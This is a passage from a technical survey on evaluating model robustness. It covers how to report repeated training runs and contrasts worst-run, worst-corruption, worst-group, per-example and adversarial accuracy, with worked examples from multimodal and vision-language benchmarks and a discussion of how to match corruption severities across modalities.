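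The warning is unreliable when there are few runs. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, trained nine language models at four training-set sizes to detect invented answers, and repeated each of the 36 combinations 59 times. For one combination, most runs scored about 0.97, but 12 of the 59 fell below the required 0.70, several close to chance. The mean was 0.884, a score that almost no run had. About 30% of the time, a set of five runs of that combination would include no failures, and the worst column would then show an excellent score.

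The minimum can also make a method look less reliable than it is. If one of five runs collapses, the minimum will be very low, whether the method collapses in 20% of runs on average or only 1%.

### Better ways to report repeated runs

The most useful change, and the easiest, is to publish the score of every run along with the number of runs. Five scores take up little more space than an average, a minimum and a standard deviation, and readers can compute all three from them. Each score should come with its seed, so that readers can match runs across methods and severities. If *Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data* and its successor had reported their results this way, readers would not need inequalities to interpret them.

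*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes a confidence interval, which describes uncertainty about the mean, from a tolerance interval, which is meant to contain a given share of individual runs. More runs shrink the confidence interval towards zero, but not the tolerance interval. Researchers need a confidence interval to tell which method is better on average, and a tolerance interval to judge how a single training run might turn out. According to the paper, five runs are too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and even 30 can be too few if the scores are heavily skewed.

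How many runs a comparison needs depends on the difference it has to detect, as Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate $s$, the standard deviation of the difference between two methods. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% level, the number of runs per method is then roughly

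$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

If we treat the runs of PDF and late fusion on NYU Depth V2 at ε = 10 as independent, $s$ is about 2.5 points. Detecting a two-point difference between the methods would take about 12 runs of each, and detecting a one-point difference would take about 48.

Pairing can reduce these numbers. *Memory or a Clock?* fixed 30 seeds in a plan written before the first run and trained both types of agent on all of them. In the fusion test, it probably helps most to give both methods the same noisy images and blank text. An unusually harsh draw then affects both methods and partly cancels out of the difference. Sharing a training seed may help less, because the same seed doesn't give two different networks comparable starting values.

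A low quantile from many runs is a better measure of accuracy on bad runs than the worst column's minimum from a few. The tenth percentile of 50 runs, roughly the fifth-lowest score, estimates a fixed property of the method and doesn't keep falling as runs are added. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports the minimum alongside the mean of the worst 20% of runs and the share of runs above a threshold. With five runs, the worst 20% is a single run, so its mean equals the minimum.

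Fifty runs are feasible on a small dataset. In a side experiment, Cao and colleagues ran 50 seeds on NYU Depth V2, but they measured how often the weights met the paper's theoretical condition. The accuracies of those models would have given a much better picture of bad runs than the minimum of five runs.

Choi and colleagues propose also reporting how often training fails. The developer chooses a required accuracy and a tolerable failure rate in advance, counts the runs that fall short, and publishes an upper bound on the true failure rate. Even if no run fails, it takes 22 runs to show with 90% confidence that at most 10% fail, 59 to show with 95% confidence that at most 5% fail, and 459 to show with 99% confidence that at most 1% fail. In their experiments, approving every combination whose mean was above the required score led to 27 approvals, including 15 combinations that failed more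 than 10% of the time. The stricter rule, which uses the upper bound, approved nine, none of which had an observed failure rate above 10%. However, it withheld approval from some good combinations, including three that probably needed only more runs.

Even many seeds cover only part of the uncertainty. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) argues that models differing only in their seed are a small and biased sample of what a method can produce, because the learning rate and other settings stay fixed. Cao and colleagues used different initial learning rates for image-text classification, scene recognition and emotion recognition. Running a hundred seeds at one of those rates would measure PDF's performance precisely at that rate, but would not show whether late fusion might match it at another.

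## Other meanings of worst case

The "worst" accuracy in the QMF and PDF tables is the lowest among repeated runs. Other researchers use "worst case" to mean a minimum over the corruptions in a test, the groups in a dataset, the damaged versions of each example, or all small changes to an input. These quantities can differ widely for the same model.

### The minimum over corruptions

Suppose a test applies $K$ corruptions to $N$ examples, with each severity counted as a separate corruption. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the model classifies example $i$ correctly under corruption $j$, and 0 if it does not. The accuracy under corruption $j$ is $A_j$, and worst-corruption accuracy is the lowest of these:

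$$A_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_{ij}, \qquad A_{\text{worst}} = \min_j A_j$$

On Food-101, QMF averages 92.92% at ε = 0, 76.03% at ε = 5 and 62.21% at ε = 10, so its worst-corruption accuracy over these settings is 62.21%. The published "worst" figure at ε = 5 is 74.68%, more than 12 points higher.

The conditions can also differ in which modalities are missing. In *On Robustness in Multimodal Learning*, McKinzie, Cheng and colleagues (2023) train a model on one set of modalities and test it on every possible set. They call the average score "performance" and the lowest score "robustness". For example, a Food-101 model might score 64.6% from the photo alone, 86.5% from the recipe alone and 92.9% from both. Its performance would be 81.3% and its robustness 64.6%. One of their summary figures averages over the possible training sets, so its "robustness" is an average of lowest scores.

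### The minimum over groups

Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any group when undamaged inputs are divided into groups. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds in the training set appear on water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land, so a model can score well on average by using the background.

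Two other datasets have similar shortcuts. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to recognise hair colour, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words like "never" are common in the contradictions. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group-robust training, average | Group-robust training, worst group |
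|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 | 60.0 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 94.8 | 41.1 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 82.5 | 65.7 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Group-robust training minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss, instead of the average loss. At first it didn't improve results on CelebA, because the network fitted its training pictures almost perfectly and no group had a high training loss. The gains in the table appeared when Sagawa and colleagues also stopped training early.

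If the shares of the groups change, overall accuracy is still a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't fall below the lowest of them. This guarantee no longer holds if the data within a group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) found that changing the mix of bird species within the minority group of the Waterbirds dataset noticeably lowered the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods.

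One could also treat the four kinds of pairs in the fusion test as groups. At ε = 10 on Food-101, the worst group would be the pairs with both inputs ruined. Every method should score about 1% on those pairs, so worst-group accuracy wouldn't separate good methods from bad ones.

### The worst case for each example

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), known as HELM, tested 30 language models on a wide range of tasks. Its robustness measure gives a model credit for an example only if the model answers every altered version correctly:

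$$A_{\text{example}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_j c_{ij}$$

The alterations are mild, such as misspellings and changes of capitalisation. The unaltered text always counts as one of the versions, so robustness can't exceed ordinary accuracy. *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation* (2022) defines the same quantity as an error rate, taking the maximum over alterations for each example and then averaging over examples. McKinzie and colleagues also use the word "robustness", but they average over examples before taking the minimum.

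The per-example measure can be far below ordinary accuracy. On questions about stories, the language model TNLG v2 had an ordinary accuracy of 72.6% but scored 38.9% on the per-example measure. For OPT, another language model, the figures were 51.3% and 8.8% on deciding whether online comments that mention Black people were toxic.

OPT's ordinary accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. A model that guessed afresh for each version would score about 50% on any single version, but it would get three out of three right only 12.5% of the time, and four out of four only 6.25% of the time. The 8.8% result shows that OPT's answers changed from version to version, but not that typos made it less accurate on any one version.

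### The minimum over all small changes

Adversarial accuracy is the share of examples that a model classifies correctly under every possible change up to a chosen size $r$:

$$A_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le r} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change, $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is its size and $y_i$ is the correct label. This is a per-example worst case over a set of changes that is infinite, or at least too large to test one by one. A search for harmful changes gives only an upper bound on adversarial accuracy, because a better search might find harmful changes that the first one missed.

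The same problem arises with text. If exactly five words of the ten-word pho recipe are blank, there are 252 possible versions, and a computer can test them all. With 50 blanks in a 100-word recipe, there are about 10²⁹, which is too many to test. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) considers film reviews in which an attacker may replace many words independently, and counts a median of 10³¹ versions per review. Its method computes an upper limit on the loss over all versions at once. If a loss at that limit would still mean a correct answer, the model is guaranteed to be right on every version. Otherwise, it may or may not be.

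In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested fusion models with three modalities against an attacker who could change only one of them. The tasks were recognising actions, detecting objects around a car and judging sentiment. For text, the attacker could replace only one word per sentence. Attacking one modality could mislead a model even when the other two were clean, and a three-modality model didn't always do better than a single-modality model under the same attack.

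Yang and colleagues' defence trains an extra network to detect the modality that is inconsistent with the others. It improved on earlier robust fusion methods by 7.8–25.2% in action recognition, but by only 1.6–6.7% in sentiment analysis. An adversarial photo, like a sharp photo of the wrong dish, may have no visible grain to show that it is unreliable.

### How the quantities are ordered

For a fixed set of corruptions, the per-example worst case is never higher than worst-corruption accuracy, which is never higher than the average over the corruptions:

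$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_j c_{ij} \;\le\; \min_j A_j \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_j A_j$$

An example's lowest result is at most its result under any particular corruption. Averaging over the examples shows that the per-example worst case is at most $A_j$ for every $j$, including the corruption with the lowest accuracy. The second inequality holds because the lowest of several numbers can't exceed their mean.

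Suppose a model faces ten inputs and three corruptions:

| Corruption | Inputs misclassified | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 70% |
| B | 4, 5 | 80% |
| C | 6 | 90% |

The average accuracy is 80% and the worst-corruption accuracy is 70%. The model is correct under all three corruptions only on inputs 7 to 10, so the per-example worst case is 40%. If B had instead failed on inputs 1 and 2, and C on input 1, every accuracy in the table would be the same, but the per-example worst case would be 70%. The per-example worst case depends on how much the failures overlap, which a table of accuracies can't show.

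Such a table still limits what the per-example worst case can be. It is lowest when no failures overlap, and it then equals 100% minus the sum of the error rates. QMF's error rates on Food-101 at the three severities add up to 68.8%, so if the same trained models faced all three severities, its per-example worst case is between 31.2% and 62.2%.

Adding a corruption to the test can lower either minimum but never raise it, while the average can rise or fall. Minima from tests with different numbers of corruptions are therefore not comparable.

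Adversarial accuracy can't be higher than per-example worst-case accuracy if the attacker is allowed to use any of the tested corruptions. This condition usually doesn't hold, because strong Gaussian noise changes an image much more than attackers are normally allowed to.

Worst-run accuracy has no fixed place in this order, because it compares different trained models under one corruption. Suppose the results in the table come from one of five runs. The lowest of the five accuracies on undamaged inputs might be 90%, above the 80% average over corruptions. If another run scored 20% under corruption C, the worst-run accuracy for C would be 20%, below the first run's per-example worst case. Worst-run accuracy is only guaranteed not to exceed the average over the same runs under the same corruption.

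### From random noise to the nearest error

A model's errors under random noise also give a clue to how close its adversarial errors are. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a model with a flat boundary between right and wrong answers. Take one correctly classified image at distance $d$ from the boundary, and make many noisy copies of it. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry a copy across. That part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The share of copies that the model gets wrong is therefore

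$$\mu = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal value is below $t$. With σ = 0.1 on the 0–1 brightness scale and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, so its noise vector has a typical length of σ√150,528, or about 39. That is about 170 times the distance to the nearest error. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the image, shifts each value by about 0.15 of a brightness step out of 255, which nobody could see. So a model can be right on 99% of visibly grainy copies and still fail on an image that looks identical to the original.

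Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula by experiment. For each test image, they found the σ that produced a 1% error rate, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. For one photo of a panda, the model classified 0.1% of noisy copies with σ = 0.08 as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. However, an attack that accepted any wrong answer found an error at only 0.024.

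The formula is less accurate for models trained on adversarial examples. One such model, for small colour photos, had its nearest errors farther away than the formula predicted. Another, for handwritten digits, resisted small attacks better than an ordinary model but did no better under random noise.

The formula can be far off when the boundary is curved. Suppose a model fails only on images that are farther than 38.96 from the clean one, in any direction. About 1% of noise vectors with σ = 0.1 are that long, so the error rate is again 1%, but the nearest error is at 38.96, not the 0.23 the formula gives. For noisy images, a bound holds whatever the boundary's shape. If the error rate μ is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies are within σΦ⁻¹(1−μ) of an error.

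The noise results for QMF and PDF can't be used in this formula, which takes the error rate for one image over many draws of noise. The tables instead give the share of different images that a model gets wrong. Two models could both have a 1% error rate in the tables even if one always fails on the same 1% of images and the other fails on 1% of the noisy copies of every image. The noise at ε = 10 is also too strong, because the formula gives a negative distance if a model fails on more than half of an image's noisy copies.

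### What randomized smoothing can certify

Randomized smoothing turns accuracy under noise into a guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier from an existing one. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise to an image many times and returns the most frequent answer. If the top answer has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has $p_B$, no change shorter than

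$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the new classifier's answer. With only two classes, this simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the same expression as the distance to a flat boundary. For a flat boundary it is exact, and for any other boundary it is a safe lower limit. In practice the probabilities are estimates from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

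The theorem assumes nothing about the original classifier, so it applies to classifiers of any size and complexity. In 2019, smoothing was the only certification method that worked on full-size ImageNet photos. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of photos and certifiably right on 49% under every change of length up to 0.5. With σ = 1, it was right on 44% and certifiably right on 12% under every change of length up to 3.0. A change of length 1.0 could alter 100 pixels by 25 brightness steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

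The certificate covers only changes up to a given length, and only for the smoothed classifier. It doesn't cover the noise used to produce it, because noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194 on a photo of 224 by 224 pixels, and the best certified radii in these experiments are a few units. Fog, rotation and blur also usually change a photo by far more than a few units. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later research that obtained larger radii and certified regions of other shapes, as well as several negative results.

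One could apply smoothing to a model like QMF by adding noise to the photo and keeping the recipe fixed. The certificate would then hold for small changes to that photo with that recipe, so blanking one more word of the recipe would require a new certificate.

### VLM-RobustBench

The gap between average and worst-corruption accuracy can be very large. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, March 2026) measured it for vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. The benchmark applies 49 types of corruption to the images and leaves the questions unchanged. Of these types, 42 come in low, mid and high severities, and seven are either on or off, such as turning the image upside down or inverting its colours, for a total of 133 settings. The corruptions include blur, noise, weather, compression, geometric distortion, covered areas, colour changes, changes of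 resolution, and added text or borders.

Saxena and colleagues tested 11 openly available models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The main comparison covers the nine models that answer directly, while the other two reason at length before answering. They used 869 questions from MMBench, where the image is usually essential, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a harder set of academic questions with ten options each.

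The paper lists each model's largest drop in accuracy. The mean drop can be calculated by multiplying two other published figures: the accuracy a model loses when the image is removed, and the average drop under the corruptions, as a share of that loss. For Qwen3-VL-4B, these are 48.2 points and 3.9%, so the mean drop is 1.9 points. The table shows the resulting accuracies on MMBench, in percent.

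| Model | Clean | Average over 133 settings | Worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 86.5 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 | 87.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 89.0 | 61.3 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 82.8 | 55.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1 | 85.8 | 57.4 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 83.9 | 57.2 |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5 | 86.1 | 55.4 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 86.3 | 54.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3 | 82.5 | 53.2 |

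Across the nine models, the average drop is 2.5 points and the worst is about 31. The ranking also changes, with Molmo2-8B fourth by average accuracy but eighth by worst-corruption accuracy. Some of these ranks depend on gaps of a point or two, which are too small to measure reliably with 869 questions.

The per-example worst case must be lower still. Molmo2-8B answered 35.4% of all questions correctly with the clean image but wrongly under its worst corruption. It therefore answered at most 53.0% of questions correctly under both conditions, and failures under the other 132 conditions can only lower that figure.

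On MMMU-Pro, the mean drops range from −0.5 to 2.6 points, and the largest drops range from 5.6 to 14.5 points. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 0.5 points higher on average with corrupted images, but it lost 7.4 points under its worst corruption, slightly more than the 7.1 it lost with no image. Chance accounts for part of the largest drops. With 532 questions, the largest of 133 drops could be about two points even if no corruption had any real effect.

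Longer reasoning didn't prevent the drop in accuracy. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-4B lost 29.5 points on MMBench in its worst setting, compared with 26.3 for the version that answers directly.

High-severity "upsample" was the worst corruption on MMBench for every model. Saxena and colleagues attribute the damage to artefacts from enlarging the image. The listed scale factor is six, so if the test then crops the image back to its original size, most of the picture is lost. That would be a simpler explanation. High-severity elastic distortion, which bends the image, came second and lowered scores by 23 to 29 points.

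Details like cropping or file format can greatly change a result. Ford and colleagues tested one model on the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. It got 57% accuracy when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% on the benchmark's published files, which were JPEG-compressed after the same noise was added.

Severity labels were also a poor guide to difficulty. On MMBench, making the image much darker at high severity lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while low-severity glass blur, which looks mild, lowered it by 8.1. In 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro, accuracy did not fall steadily from low to high severity. Those cases include reversals of a single question, so some are probably due to chance. The reversal is clearer for glass blur, which lowered the Qwen models' accuracy by 7.0 points at low severity and 4.1 at high severity.

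Gaussian noise was not among the five most harmful corruptions for any of the nine models at any severity, so a test using only Gaussian noise would have missed their worst failures. However, the strongest noise tested was only σ = 0.10, well below the harshest level in ImageNet-C.

Some of the 49 corruption types can change the right answer. If a question asks what is on the left of the picture, a horizontal flip makes the original answer wrong. Horizontal flips lower MMBench scores by 6.9 points, but some of the answers marked wrong may correctly describe the flipped image. One corruption that changes the right answer has little effect on an average over 133 settings, but it can determine the minimum.

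### Matching the measure to the decision

The average over corruptions can predict the total number of errors, as long as the corruptions are mixed in realistic proportions. If a service resizes every photo in the same way, its developers need the accuracy under that resizing and can ignore most of the other 132 settings.

Worst-corruption accuracy is more useful when one unknown condition may affect every input for a long time. For example, a city might install the same model in hundreds of traffic cameras, some of which will spend whole days in fog. A model's accuracy on any mixture of the tested corruptions is at least as high as its worst-corruption accuracy, although an untested corruption could be worse. Saxena and colleagues likewise recommend worst-case drops for judging deployment risk, and a measure averaged over corruptions for ranking models.

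A company deciding whether a model is good enough for all its customers needs worst-group accuracy. A food app with mostly Italian recipes could have high average accuracy and still fail on nearly every Vietnamese dish.

The per-example worst case matters when one failure among many attempts is enough to cause harm. For example, a spammer can send the same message with different misspellings until one gets past a spam filter. If the spammer can also search for the filter's weaknesses, adversarial accuracy is the relevant measure.

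Adversarial accuracy can't replace worst-corruption accuracy. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training made a model more resistant to small attacks but lowered its accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% when image contrast was reduced the most.

Worst-run accuracy concerns the risk of a bad training run, so it doesn't help in choosing between a model that fails on foggy images and one that fails on text with typos.

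If researchers published whether each run classified each example correctly under each corruption, readers could calculate most of these measures themselves. For five runs of one method on Food-101 at three severities, this data would take one bit for each of 325,425 answers, or about 41 kilobytes.

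## How much information a corruption leaves

Image noise is measured in brightness and blanking as a share of words, and neither measure can be converted into the other. Whether text or images look more fragile therefore depends on which noise level an experimenter pairs with which share of blanks. At ε = 5 on Food-101, for example, the damaged photos are nearly useless, while about half of the damaged recipes are still enough to identify the right dish. If accuracy drops more with damaged photos than with damaged recipes at that setting, the difference reflects the choice of setting and is little evidence about photos and recipes in general.

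A natural common unit is the information that a damaged input $X'$ still carries about the label $Y$:

$$I(Y;X') = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X')$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the input, and $H(Y \mid X')$ is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing it, both in bits. With 101 equally common dishes, $H(Y)$ is 6.66 bits. Photos would carry all 6.66 bits if each one identified the dish, and 5.66 bits if each one narrowed the choice to two equally likely dishes. Completely blank recipes carry almost no information about the dish.

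Nobody can calculate this quantity for real photos, because it requires the true probability of each dish given each possible picture. A classifier provides only a lower limit. If its average log loss on the damaged inputs is $L$ bits, the inputs carry at least $H(Y) - L$ bits about the dish, and may carry more. Low accuracy can therefore mean that the corruption removed the information or that the model failed to use it, and only the second is a lack of robustness.

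### Opposite results from two benchmarks

Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, found that models were more sensitive to perturbed images than to perturbed text. They tested 12 models on five tasks, such as matching captions to pictures and describing pictures. They applied 17 image perturbations at five severities and 16 text perturbations, which ranged from typos to translating a sentence into another language and back. They measured the relative loss $(s_c - s_p)/s_c$, where $s_c$ is the score on clean inputs and $s_p$ the score on perturbed ones. Zoom blur was the most damaging image perturbation, and typos and other changes to single characters were the most damaging text perturbations.

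However, the design protected the meaning of the text. Qiu and colleagues kept a perturbed sentence only if a language network rated its meaning as close enough to the original. Otherwise they perturbed the original again, up to 100 times, and removed the sentence from the benchmark if no version passed. Five of the 16 text perturbations only rephrase the sentence, for example from active to passive, so they remove almost no information. The images mostly received ImageNet-C's severity levels, which can hide a lot of detail. Models should therefore lose less accuracy from the text perturbations.

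Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Modality Fault Lines*. They tested 14 models on 273 multiple-choice questions, each with text, sound, and either a picture or video frames. They corrupted one modality at a time, using 14 types of corruption at severities of 10, 30, 50 and 70. At severity 70, accuracy fell by an average of about 8.8 points when the text was corrupted, 5.1 for sound and 3.1 for images. In all 14 models, accuracy fell faster with increasing severity for text than for sound or images.

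This time the choice of corruptions made the images look robust. Four corruptions affect text and seven affect images, but several of the seven, such as lower resolution and defocus blur, have little effect. Gaussian noise lowered the models' accuracy by 11.4 points on average, and dropping words lowered it by 11.3. The other six image corruptions lowered it by an average of only 1.7 points. If the benchmark had used only Gaussian noise and dropped words, the drops for images and text would have been nearly the same.

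Even the tie depends on the settings, because sharing the label "severity 70" doesn't make the two corruptions equally severe. For text, it means that 70% of the words are missing, while for noise it means a standard deviation of 90, presumably on the 0–255 brightness scale. That is 0.35 on the 0–1 scale, close to the harshest level of ImageNet-C.

### Matching the severities

The cheapest way to match two corruptions is to make them equally harmful to classifiers that use one modality each. Because the classifiers start from different accuracies, it is better to compare the share of above-chance accuracy that each one keeps:

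$$r_m(s) = \frac{A_m(s) - g}{A_m(0) - g}$$

$A_m(s)$ is the accuracy of the classifier for modality $m$ on inputs damaged at severity $s$, and $g$ is the accuracy of guessing. At ε = 5 on Food-101, the estimates for damaged inputs are 55% for recipes and 6% for photos. To raise the photo estimate to 55%, an experimenter would reduce the image noise until the photo classifier scored about 36% on noisy photos.

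This match holds only for the classifiers that produced it. Kang and colleagues' results illustrate the problem, although their models also had the other modalities intact. Gemini 3 Flash scored about the same with 70% of the words missing (67.4%) as with the strongest image noise (67.8%), but Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 64.1% with the missing words and 70.4% with the noise. Even losing half the words hurt Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus more than the strongest noise did. If every paper used the same pair of reference classifiers, their settings would still be comparable with one another.

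Human accuracy is a reference point that doesn't depend on the models under test. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) used it to choose 27 objects and events, such as a barking dog or a ticking clock, that people recognise about equally well from a video (94.5%), a written description (94.4%) or a sound (93.1%). Answering a question in the benchmark requires recognising the object or event and knowing a fact about it, such as the number of strings on a guitar.

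Al Nazi and colleagues then replaced whole modalities with material about a different object, for example by replacing the sound of a dog with the sound of a bell. On average across ten models, replacing the text lowered accuracy by 19.5 points, replacing the video lowered it by 6.1 points, and replacing the sound had almost no effect. Because people could recognise the objects equally well from each modality, these results are better evidence that models rely on text than a comparison of arbitrary noise levels would be. However, the test used false content, and a model that relies on a false description might still perform well when a description is full of blanks. Al Nazi and colleagues also acknowledge that the descriptions may contain helpful cues beyond the object's identity.

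An experimenter could match noise with blanks by measuring human accuracy at several severities of each and pairing the levels with equal scores. This is expensive, and it assumes that the same damage is hard for people and for networks. That assumption fails for typos that people read easily but networks misread.

A full grid tests every severity of one corruption against every severity of the other, so the two don't need to be matched. This takes more computing time but no extra training.

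### Blur against replaced words

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* tests four models on 2,765 questions, using every combination of six levels of image blur and six levels of word replacement. In every question the passage and the picture support different answers. For example, the passage describes a grey sky and the picture shows a blue one. Neither answer counts as correct, so the experiment measures which source a model follows.

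The paper describes this preference with log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more probable the model finds the text's answer than the picture's. Its formula is

$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

The term $\pi_0$ is the preference given the question alone. The evidence $e_T$ is how much the passage alone shifts that preference, and $e_V$ is how much the picture alone shifts it. The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are fixed for a given model and dataset.

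Suppose the question alone favours neither answer, the text makes its answer nine times as probable as the image's, and the image makes its answer four times as probable as the text's. Then $e_T = \ln 9 \approx 2.20$ and $e_V = -\ln 4 \approx -1.39$. With both weights at 1, the sum is 0.81, and the model gives the text's answer a probability of 69%. With a text weight of 0.6, the sum is −0.07 and the probability falls to 48%. Two models that read both sources equally well can therefore favour different answers because they weight the text differently.

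To test the formula, the researchers fitted the weights on the 11 conditions with at most one damaged source and predicted the 25 conditions with two. The formula explained 80–86% of the variance in preferences for three models and 69% for Gemma 3. A rule that follows the more confident source explained 22 to 35 percentage points less. Adding a term for interaction between text and picture made almost no difference. The fitted weights also worked nearly as well when the researchers instead covered parts of the picture and made the passage less relevant.

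Since $e_T$ and $e_V$ have the same unit, another way to match severities is to choose a level of blur and a share of replaced words that leave equally strong evidence. Without any damage, the text evidence was already 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence, partly because a passage states its answer outright, so damaging both equally would not give a fair comparison.

The grid also shows that the same severity can have different effects even within one modality. On scanned documents, where the answer is often in small print, the mildest blur (2 pixels wide) was enough to make Qwen3.5-4B switch from the picture's answer to the text's. On photographs, the model shifted gradually as the blur increased.

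The weights in the formula are constant, but a damaged source still loses influence because its evidence shrinks towards zero. A late-fusion model with fixed weights gets much the same benefit if its classifiers become less certain when their inputs are damaged. It fails when a classifier stays confident, as the invented photo classifier does when it gives ramen 0.8 on a ruined picture of pho. Dynamic weights are therefore most useful for correcting misplaced confidence.

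### Text, images and sound damaged together

Kang and colleagues also tested four of their models on 29 joint settings, 18 that damage two modalities and 11 that damage all three. Most combine dropped words, Gaussian noise and muted sound, and the rest swap in another corruption, such as shuffled words or covered parts of the picture. The table shows percent accuracy for the main combinations of text and image damage and for the single corruptions.

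| Words missing | Noise σ | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 80.95 | 84.15 | 74.50 | 73.63 |
| 70% | None | 67.40 | 72.57 | 63.14 | 64.10 |
| None | 90 | 67.79 | 73.57 | 65.41 | 70.37 |
| 30% | 40 | 71.55 | 76.14 | 63.84 | 67.96 |
| 30% | 90 | 70.14 | 76.60 | 63.45 | 63.01 |
| 70% | 40 | 72.50 | 76.47 | 66.47 | 70.37 |
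| 70% | 90 | 71.43 | 77.75 | 65.05 | 65.88 |

With the strongest noise, all 14 models did better with 70% of the words missing than with 30% missing, by an average of 2.0 points. Kang and colleagues suggest that models may rely more on the picture when the text is visibly broken. That would fit the idea that obvious damage is easier to discount than damage that leaves the text fluent.

Another comparison in the table weakens this explanation. With 70% of the words missing, all four models scored higher when the pictures were heavily noised than when they were clean, by 5.2 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Noise can't restore missing words, and although human reviewers removed noisy pictures they couldn't interpret, these were only about 2% of the total, too few to produce a five-point gap. The single and joint runs probably differed in some other way, so a two-point difference between rows is weak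 evidence about how models combine their inputs.

Kang and colleagues also say that every model did worst when 30% of the words were missing and the noise was strongest. Their figures support this only for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. The other two models did worst when all three modalities were damaged.

Joint damage usually lowered accuracy by less than the sum of the separate losses. This was true on average for each of the four models and each of the four combinations of modalities, although five of the 16 differences were not statistically significant. The gap ranged from 0.9 to 22.6 points. One likely reason is that a question a model already gets wrong without the words can't be lost again to noise. The unexplained difference between single and joint runs may also account for some of the gap.

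On Food-101 at ε = 10, ruining both inputs instead does more damage than the sum of ruining each alone. A model that ignores ruined inputs loses about 6 points when the photo is ruined and 28 when the recipe is, but about 92 when both are. The photo and recipe can stand in for each other, so the model loses little accuracy unless both are ruined, when it loses nearly all of it. Corruptions that leave some information in every modality don't cause this near-total loss. Whether joint damage is milder or harsher than the sum of its parts thus depends on how much information each corruption leaves, and a result from one severity may not apply to another.

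### Inputs without a recoverable answer

A wrong answer does not show a lack of robustness when nothing in the input identifies the label any more. *Enhancing Vision Language Corruption Robustness using Cross-Distribution & Prompted Denoisers* (Latif et al., 2026) makes this point about questions with corrupted images and wording. Human annotators answered about 80% of these questions correctly. Latif and colleagues conclude that most of the questions remain answerable and that models should also be expected to lose about 20%. The 20% figure assumes that people would answer nearly every clean question correctly.

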